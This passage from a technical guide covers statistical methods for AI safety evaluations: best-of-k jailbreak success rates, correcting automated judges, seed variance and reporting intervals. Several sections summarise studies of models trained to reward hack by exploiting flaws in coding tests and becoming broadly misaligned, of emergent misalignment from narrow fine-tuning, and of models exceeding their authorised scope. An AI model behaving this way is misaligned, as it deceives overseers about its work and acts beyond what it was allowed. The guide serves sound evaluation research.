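An attacker can keep trying, so some tests count an attack on a request as successful if any of *k* responses is harmful. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This measures something different from the single-attempt rate, and comparing the two can be badly misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses per request, while another scored 31% using one response per request. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attack has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

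The score is still an average over requests, so an evaluator can resample requests as usual, but each row needs the right value. Given *c* harmful responses out of *n*, an unbiased estimate for any *k* up to *n* is the share of all possible sets of *k* responses that include at least one harmful one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With one harmful response in 20, the estimate for ten attempts is 50%. Putting the observed 5% into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would give only 40%.

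Resampling cannot reliably estimate the chance of success over far more attempts than the number of responses collected. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 20 responses will include no successes 82% of the time. Every resample of those responses will then also contain none, giving an estimated chance of zero for success within 100 attempts, when the true chance is 63%.

Estimating larger values of *k* requires a model of how the success chances vary between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that they follow a beta distribution. They fit its parameters α and β to the success counts, and then extrapolate from *n* attempts to *N*:

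success within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

If 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 92% within 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The evaluator can get an interval by resampling requests and refitting α each time, but this assumes the beta distribution is right. Rankings of attack methods can also change with *k*. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

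The evaluator should estimate seed variance separately at each *k*, using the *k*-attempt score of every checkpoint. If retraining raised a request's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% per attempt, the single-attempt score would barely move, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would rise from 63% to 86%.

### Worst-case scores

Some evaluations report the highest failure rate on any prompt. The ordinary bootstrap fails for a maximum, because no resample can contain a value above the observed one. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof of this failure. Each observation, including the largest, appears in about 63% of resamples, so most replicates repeat the observed maximum. The upper end of the interval usually equals the reported score.

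One remedy is the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap, in which each resample has fewer observations than the original sample. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) notes that this method can estimate the distribution of a maximum correctly under certain conditions, and *moonboot* (2024) implements it in R. The evaluator has to choose *m* and rescale the result to the full sample size, and the right scaling depends on how the largest values are distributed.

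A simpler option is to bound how often prompts would score above the highest score in the test. With 200 independent prompts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of similar prompts would do so. The calculation is the same as for zero failures and requires no assumption about the distribution of scores, but it doesn't limit how badly those prompts could score.

Deployment may involve millions of prompts, so that remainder matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, and uses extreme-value distributions to predict how the largest probability will grow with the number of queries. The paper leaves uncertainty estimates for these forecasts to future work. The forecasts also depend on the test queries resembling those in deployment.

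The worst result among several categories also tends to overstate the true failure rate. If a model fails on exactly 5% of prompts in each of 16 policy areas and the test has 50 prompts per area, the highest measured failure rate will be about 11% on average. As with selected prompts, the evaluator can use half of the prompts to find the worst area and the other half to measure its rate.

### Correcting a judge that is often wrong

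A judge's consistent errors can be far larger than the interval around the score, and no resampling reveals them. In Chang and colleagues' study, the average non-refusal rate over all models was 52.8% based on the automated judge's labels. The researchers lowered their estimate to 27.8% after checking a sample of those labels by hand. For one model, the prompt bootstrap would have given an interval of only about ±1.2 points around a score that was roughly 25 points too high.

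The correction starts from two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of true failures that the judge flags. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge's expected rate *p* consists of correct flags and false alarms:

*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language model judges:

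θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In Chang and colleagues' audit of 383 responses, weighted to represent the full test, people found 29.7% to be non-refusals. The judge flagged 97.7% of those, and its false alarms made up 25.9% of all responses. It therefore falsely flagged 0.259/0.703, or 36.8%, of the refusals, so its specificity was 63.2%. Correcting the judge's non-refusal rate of 52.8% gives (0.528 − 0.368)/(0.977 − 0.368), or about 26%.

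Chang and colleagues got 27.8% by multiplying the judge's rate by its precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed, using a separate precision for each of two prompt sources. Their method and the formula above nearly agree here because the audited responses came from the same models as the score. They would disagree on a safer model, since precision falls when true failures become rarer. If the judge flagged 40% of such a model's responses, multiplying by the overall precision of 52.8% would give 21%, while the formula above would give 5%.

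### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

Var(θ) = [Var(*p*) + (1 − θ)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m₀* + θ² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m₁*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of responses that people labelled as acceptable and as failed. Lee and colleagues use *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for the first term. If the target is a recipe's average, the evaluator can use the variance from the crossed table instead.

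Suppose the 20% failure rate in the example with five checkpoints and 400 prompts came from the judge, and that an audit of 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses put both its sensitivity and specificity at 95%. The corrected rate is 16.7%. The three terms in the brackets are 4.40, 3.30 and 0.13 squared percentage points. Dividing their sum by 0.9² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 before the correction. The interval runs from about 10% to 23%.

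Nearly all of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most responses are acceptable. Labelling 160 acceptable responses and 40 failures would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points with the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues label a small pilot sample first and use it to choose the split.

A bootstrap can do the same calculation for scores without a variance formula.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
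    p  = judged score after resampling prompts, checkpoints or both
    Se = share flagged in a resample of the labelled failures
    Sp = share not flagged in a resample of the labelled acceptable responses
    save (p + Sp - 1) / (Se + Sp - 1)
```

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers were similar. Each replicate resampled the 82 reviewed papers and redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar labelled pairs.

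Chang and colleagues' interval for the corrected 27.8%, from 23.0% to 32.4%, covers only the uncertainty from choosing which responses to audit and leaves out the uncertainty from prompts. Including both would hardly widen it, since the audit contributes a standard error of about 2.4 points and 3,212 independent prompts would contribute about 0.3 points.

### When the judge treats models differently

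These corrections all assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the audited and scored responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes more false alarms on one model and misses more failures on the other, the models' expected scores are 60% and 46%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that sharing one audit across models depends on this assumption. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it.

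Even a judge with constant error rates distorts the seed variance. It multiplies every true difference between checkpoints by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 0.609 in Chang and colleagues' audit. Dividing by this factor would raise the standard deviation between pretraining runs from 2.7 points on the judge's scale to a true value of about 4.4 points. Multiplying by precision would instead lower it to 1.4, so the choice of correction changes the estimated seed effect threefold.

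Human labels for four models of one recipe offer a limited check on the judge. The judged rates ranged from 45.3% to 49.3% and the human-labelled rates from 26.7% to 33.9%, so the true spread seems to be wider than the judged one. The model with the lowest human-labelled rate also tied for the highest judged rate. With fewer than 300 labelled responses per model, chance could explain some of this, but the judge's ranking of retrained models is not reliable at this scale.

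*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found even larger problems when judges classified responses to jailbreaks. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four common safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time, and their accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic. The judges often made the same mistakes, so a panel vote is no substitute for human labels. But the study labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify, so the figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on a full test set.

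False alarms distort *k*-attempt scores the most. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, attacks on a model that never complies would appear to succeed 63% of the time within 100 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

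When failures are rare, people can often read every flagged response and remove the false alarms, but failures the judge missed are harder to rule out. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 independent responses and people confirm 40 of them, a rate of 0.4%. If they also read 500 random unflagged responses and find no failures, the exact upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged responses is 0.74%. The missed failures could therefore outnumber the confirmed ones, and reading more unflagged responses would narrow the interval more than running more prompts.

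## Choosing the design and reporting the result

An evaluator can narrow an interval by adding training runs, prompts or responses, and the variance formula for the crossed table shows how much each would help. In the running example, the true rates of models from different training runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Testing one model on 4,000 prompts gives an estimate of the recipe's rate with a standard error of 3.07 points, and adding more prompts could not bring that below 3.00. Testing five models on the same 400 prompts lowers the standard error to 2.10 points with half as many responses.

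The cost of training determines which design is cheaper. If generating and judging one response costs one unit and a training run costs *T* units, the single-model design costs *T* + 4,000 units and the five-model design costs 5*T* + 2,000. The two cost the same when *T* is 500. Below that, the five-model design is both cheaper and more precise.

### From the variance formula to a budget

Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 2 points, which is a variance *V* of 0.0004. With one response per prompt, solving the variance formula for *N* gives the number of prompts that *S* models need:

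*N* = (*BS* + *C* + *E*)/(*SV* − *A*)

| Models | Prompts needed | Total responses | Cheapest when *T* is | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1,131 | 3,393 | above 941 | 6.2 points |
| 4 | 613 | 2,452 | 92 to 941 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 472 | 2,360 | below 92 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 407 | 2,442 | never | 4.1 |

Two models can't reach the target standard error of 2 points because the seed effect alone contributes 3/√2, or 2.12 points, to the standard error. The other designs all have a standard error of 2 points, but their intervals differ because the *t* multiplier is larger with fewer runs. Adding a fourth model shortens the interval by about a quarter, so an evaluator who needs a narrow interval shouldn't choose a design by its standard error alone.

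Training usually takes far more compute than 941 responses. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give safe but more helpful answers to sensitive requests. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, training took 19.4 processor hours, generating the test responses took 0.24 and judging them took 0.74. If they tested on the fifth of their 4,206 prompts that they held out, *T* is roughly 17,000.

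At that price, the evaluator should test every trained model on every suitable prompt. Testing the five models on 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would raise the total cost by about a fifth and reduce the half-width from 4.4 to 3.7 points. Collecting five responses to each of the 400 prompts would help much less, reducing the standard error from 2.10 to 2.06.

For a fixed budget of *M*, measured in responses, the number of models is *M*/(*T* + *N*). Substituting this into the variance formula and minimising gives

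*N* = √((*BM* + (*C* + *E*)*T*)/*A*)

With *T* at 17,000, five models on 400 prompts cost 87,000. For the same budget, the formula gives about 3,160 prompts and 4.3 models. Rounding down to four models allows 4,750 prompts and would lower the standard error from 2.10 to 1.57 points. But the interval's half-width would rise slightly, from 4.4 to 4.6 points, because the *t* multiplier, which the formula omits, is larger with fewer models. With fewer than about ten models, computing the interval for each design within the budget is worthwhile.

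When one training stage takes much less compute than the stage before it, the evaluator also has to decide how often to repeat the smaller stage. The most efficient number of safety-training runs per pretraining run is the square root of the product of two ratios: pretraining compute to safety-training compute, and safety-training variance to pretraining variance. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, pretraining took about 745 processor hours and safety training about 30, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points, so the most efficient number is √(745/30 × 2.1²/2.7²), or about four. Four safety-training runs on each base model give the same precision as one on each, with about 20% less training compute, because fewer base models are needed.

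### What a pilot can settle

All these calculations need values for *A*, *B*, *C* and *E*. Two checkpoints that each answer a few hundred prompts twice are enough for useful estimates of *B*, *C* and *E*, because those estimates draw on all the prompts. The estimate of *A* is much less certain because it depends on the number of training runs.

If three pilot runs have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.6 to 19 points. With five runs and the same standard deviation, the interval is 1.8 to 8.6 points. These intervals assume that scores are normally distributed. The pilot's standard deviation is also more likely to be too low than too high. With three runs, it is too low 63% of the time.

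A cautious evaluator can therefore plan with a larger standard deviation than the pilot's. Multiplying the pilot's standard deviation by 2.1 for three runs, or by 1.6 for five, gives a value that exceeds the true standard deviation about 80% of the time. If the pilot estimate is 3 points and the target standard error is 2 points, the evaluator would need at least 11 models after a three-run pilot, but only 6 after a five-run pilot. The pilot runs count towards that total if the recipe and the test stay the same. The evaluator should use only the spread of the pilot scores to set the number of runs, because stopping when the average looks good would bias the result.

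### With only one checkpoint

Developers often can't afford a second training run. With a single checkpoint, an evaluator can estimate that checkpoint's rate on similar prompts, and a paired comparison can show that one checkpoint is safer than another. Neither result shows that one training method is safer than another, but the evaluator can calculate how much seed variance would overturn such a claim about the methods.

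For a difference *d* between two checkpoints, with a paired standard error *s* from the prompts, the break-even standard deviation between seeds is

√(((*d*/1.96)² − *s*²)/2)

In the earlier comparison of two models on the same 400 prompts, *d* was 5 points and *s* was 1.6. The result would extend to the training methods only if each method's checkpoints varied by less than the break-even value of 1.4 points. Chang and colleagues found a standard error of 3.44 points for a single model, which suggests that a 5-point gap between two checkpoints is weak evidence about their training methods.

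To judge whether the true seed variance is above the break-even value, developers can use cheaper experiments that vary part of the training.

| Proxy | What varies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last saved versions of one run | Training steps near the end | Other initial weights and data orders |
| Retraining a small model | All the training randomness | Any change in seed variance with size |
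| Repeating only the safety training | The safety-training seed | The pretraining run |

The saved versions require no extra training. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. Such fluctuations help identify tests that are sensitive to the seed, but they don't measure the seed variance, because a run could settle at an unusually unsafe level and still have steady scores.

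Their measure also needs adjusting for safety scores because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. If a model's harmful compliance rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, its relative noise is 30%. The same results expressed as a 99% safe response rate have a relative noise of only 0.3%. The standard deviation in percentage points is 0.3 in both cases, so reporting it directly avoids the discrepancy.

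Small models can also help choose the test. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 different datasets, to predict how the datasets would rank at 1 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within runs. Benchmarks with a high ratio tended to give the same ranking at both sizes, with a correlation of 0.79. None of the benchmarks measured safety, and a stable ranking of datasets doesn't imply that seed variance stays the same as models grow.

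Repeating only the safety training is enough if the base model is a fixed part of the recipe. If the base model could vary, this approach misses the variance from pretraining, which was the larger part in Chang and colleagues' study.

### What published intervals support

Four safety papers from 2026 show that the meaning of an error bar depends on what the researchers repeated. Manoranjan and colleagues wanted to retrain with several seeds but lacked the resources to do so for every model. As a proxy, they kept two trained models fixed and generated five responses to each of 50 prompts. One model's responses beat the original model's in helpfulness on 89.4% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the five rounds.

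The appendix calls this "multi-seed sampling variance", but the seeds affect only decoding. The 3.9 points also apply only to a test of 50 prompts. On the full held-out set of about 840, decoding noise would be about a quarter as large if it is independent across prompts. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't replace retraining. They also bootstrapped the prompts, which gave an interval from 88.2% to 93.3% for this model's win rate excluding ties. That interval supports a claim about the trained model on similar prompts.

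Training every model with two more seeds might have been feasible. Smaller models need proportionally less compute, according to the paper, and its seven models total about 159 billion parameters. At the rate listed for the 70-billion-parameter model, training and testing two more seeds of each model would take roughly 90 processor hours, or about a day on the four processors used for that model.

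Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, using one seed for all 104 combinations. Their score is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 if the model became as misaligned as the test can measure. They resampled only the test items, so their intervals show how much the scores of these particular fine-tuned models would vary on similar test items. The intervals are very narrow, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B.

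The break-even calculation shows which of the paper's rankings depend on the seed. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220 and the next model up, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.236, with intervals that don't overlap. Each score averages 13 training runs. If the intervals are about equally wide and the seed errors are independent across datasets, a seed standard deviation of 0.018 per run would make the gap statistically insignificant. That is less than 2% of the scale, and changing the fine-tuning seed has moved other safety scores by more than 2 points. The gap between the two most affected models, which scored 0.565 and 0.306, would remain significant even with a seed standard deviation of 0.3.

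Domingues and colleagues say their intervals leave out variation across training seeds. But they argue that training randomness cannot explain the differences between misaligned models and their harmless controls, because each pair shared a seed. Sharing a seed doesn't remove the interaction between seed and data, which would take more seeds to measure. The near-zero shifts in the controls are better evidence, since they recur across many separate training runs.

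*HARC* presents a fine-tuning method that links a model's internal signals for harm and refusal. The paper reports three training seeds for its own method and one for each competing method. The spread across the three seeds helps show whether the method's own results are repeatable, but a comparison also depends on how much the competitors' results vary across seeds. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HARC refused 3.5% of the benign XSTest prompts, compared with 11.3% for Circuit Breakers, a competing method. This 7.8-point gap comes from one run of each method, and it is about the same size as the largest XSTest difference between two seeds of one recipe in *Safety for Whom?*.

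Spreading the seeds more evenly would have made the comparisons more precise. If both methods have a seed standard deviation of σ, three runs of one and one run of the other give a standard error of 1.15σ for the difference. Two runs of each give 1.00σ and also make it possible to estimate the competitor's seed variance. When one method is compared with *k* others, the most efficient split gives it √*k* times as many runs as each competitor. HARC had four competitors that required training, so it should have had about twice as many seeds as each of them, for example four for HARC and two for each competitor.

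The paper also defines its attack score in two different ways. The main text counts an attack as successful if the judge finds that the model complied, while an appendix defines the score as the average of the judge's 1-to-5 ratings, rescaled to 0 to 1. If each prompt had one response, a reported score of 0.655 on 100 prompts fits only the appendix's definition. Under that definition, a model that answered every prompt with a warning or impartial general information, which earns a rating of 2, would have an "attack success rate" of 25% without ever complying.

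Of the four, Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides the strongest evidence about training runs. They used reinforcement learning to teach a Llama model to reward hack, which here means passing coding tests by exploiting flaws instead of solving the problems. Models trained this way often become misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny tested whether first training the model on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would prevent this. They ran the reinforcement learning four times with the documents and five times without.

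The error bars in their main figure come from a bootstrap of evaluation samples pooled across runs, so they show how much the scores would vary with new samples from the same trained models. An appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without had scores from 0.25 to 0.36. This is the most extreme of the 126 ways to split the nine scores into groups of four and five, so the permutation test gives its smallest possible *p*-value, 1/126 (about 0.008).

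This result supports the claim that the documents made the outcome worse and that new reinforcement learning runs would show the same effect. But the four runs appear to start from one document-trained model. If so, they are nested seeds, and the *p*-value doesn't account for how results would vary if the document training were repeated.

The scores are also rare evidence of how much reinforcement learning can vary between runs. If the scores are normally distributed, their range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.05 without the documents and 0.09 with them, including some evaluation noise. These models were trained to misbehave, so ordinary safety training may vary less.

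### Error bars in system cards

A system card describes a specific model being released, so an interval for that checkpoint on similar prompts is usually appropriate. Readers still need to know that this is what the interval covers, and Anthropic doesn't define the ± values noted earlier.

Labels can be unclear even when they mention a method. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* found that AI companies that plot error bars mostly show one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Anthropic labelled some recent benchmark results as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. Read literally, this means resampling the responses to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, so the interval would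 reflect decoding noise on that test but not the choice of problems.

Anthropic also describes the factual accuracy of Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". A paired interval for the difference would be more informative, because separate error bars can overlap even when the difference is significant. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals just touch, the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.006. That figure assumes the scores are independent and similarly precise.

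A report that gives a score of zero should also give the number of trials. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large unless the test was very small. But no failures in 100 independent cases would leave an upper limit of 3.6% on GPT-6 Astra's true rate, compared with 0.37% for no failures in 1,000. Neither limit would cover behaviour in scenarios very different from those tested. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

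### A reporting template

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a safety score, filled in for the running example. It assumes the five checkpoints come from separate safety-training runs on one base model. With a single checkpoint, the target quantity becomes that checkpoint's rate on similar prompts, and the entry for seed variance should read "not measured".

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
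| Target quantity | The recipe's average harmful compliance rate, over new safety-training runs on the same base model and new prompts from the same source |
| Training runs | 5, with different seeds; judged rates of 15.75%, 18.25%, 19.5%, 22.75% and 23.75% |
| Prompts | 400 independent harmful requests, the same for every checkpoint, chosen without testing any of them |
| Responses | 1 per prompt and checkpoint, at the temperature used in deployment |
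| Estimate | 20.0% before correcting for judge errors |
| Variance components | In squared percentage points of the average: seed 1.80, prompts 2.25, interaction and decoding noise together 0.35 |
| Interval | 95% confidence interval from 15.6% to 24.4%; standard error 2.10 points, *t* multiplier with 16.5 degrees of freedom |
| What was resampled | Nothing; variance from a two-way analysis of variance over checkpoints and prompts |
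| Judge | Named model and version, with its full instructions; sensitivity and specificity both 95%, from human labels on 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses |
| Corrected estimate | 16.7%, with an interval from about 10% to 23% that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates |
| Not covered | New pretraining runs, other training data, other kinds of request, other judges |
| Software | Package names and versions, analysis code and the table of 2,000 verdicts; for a bootstrap, also the number of replicates and the random seed |

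Publishing the table of verdicts matters most because it lets others recompute the interval for a different target quantity. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the estimate, the interval and what the interval covers: "After correction for judge errors, the recipe's harmful compliance rate is 16.7% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 23%, covering new safety-training runs and similar prompts)."
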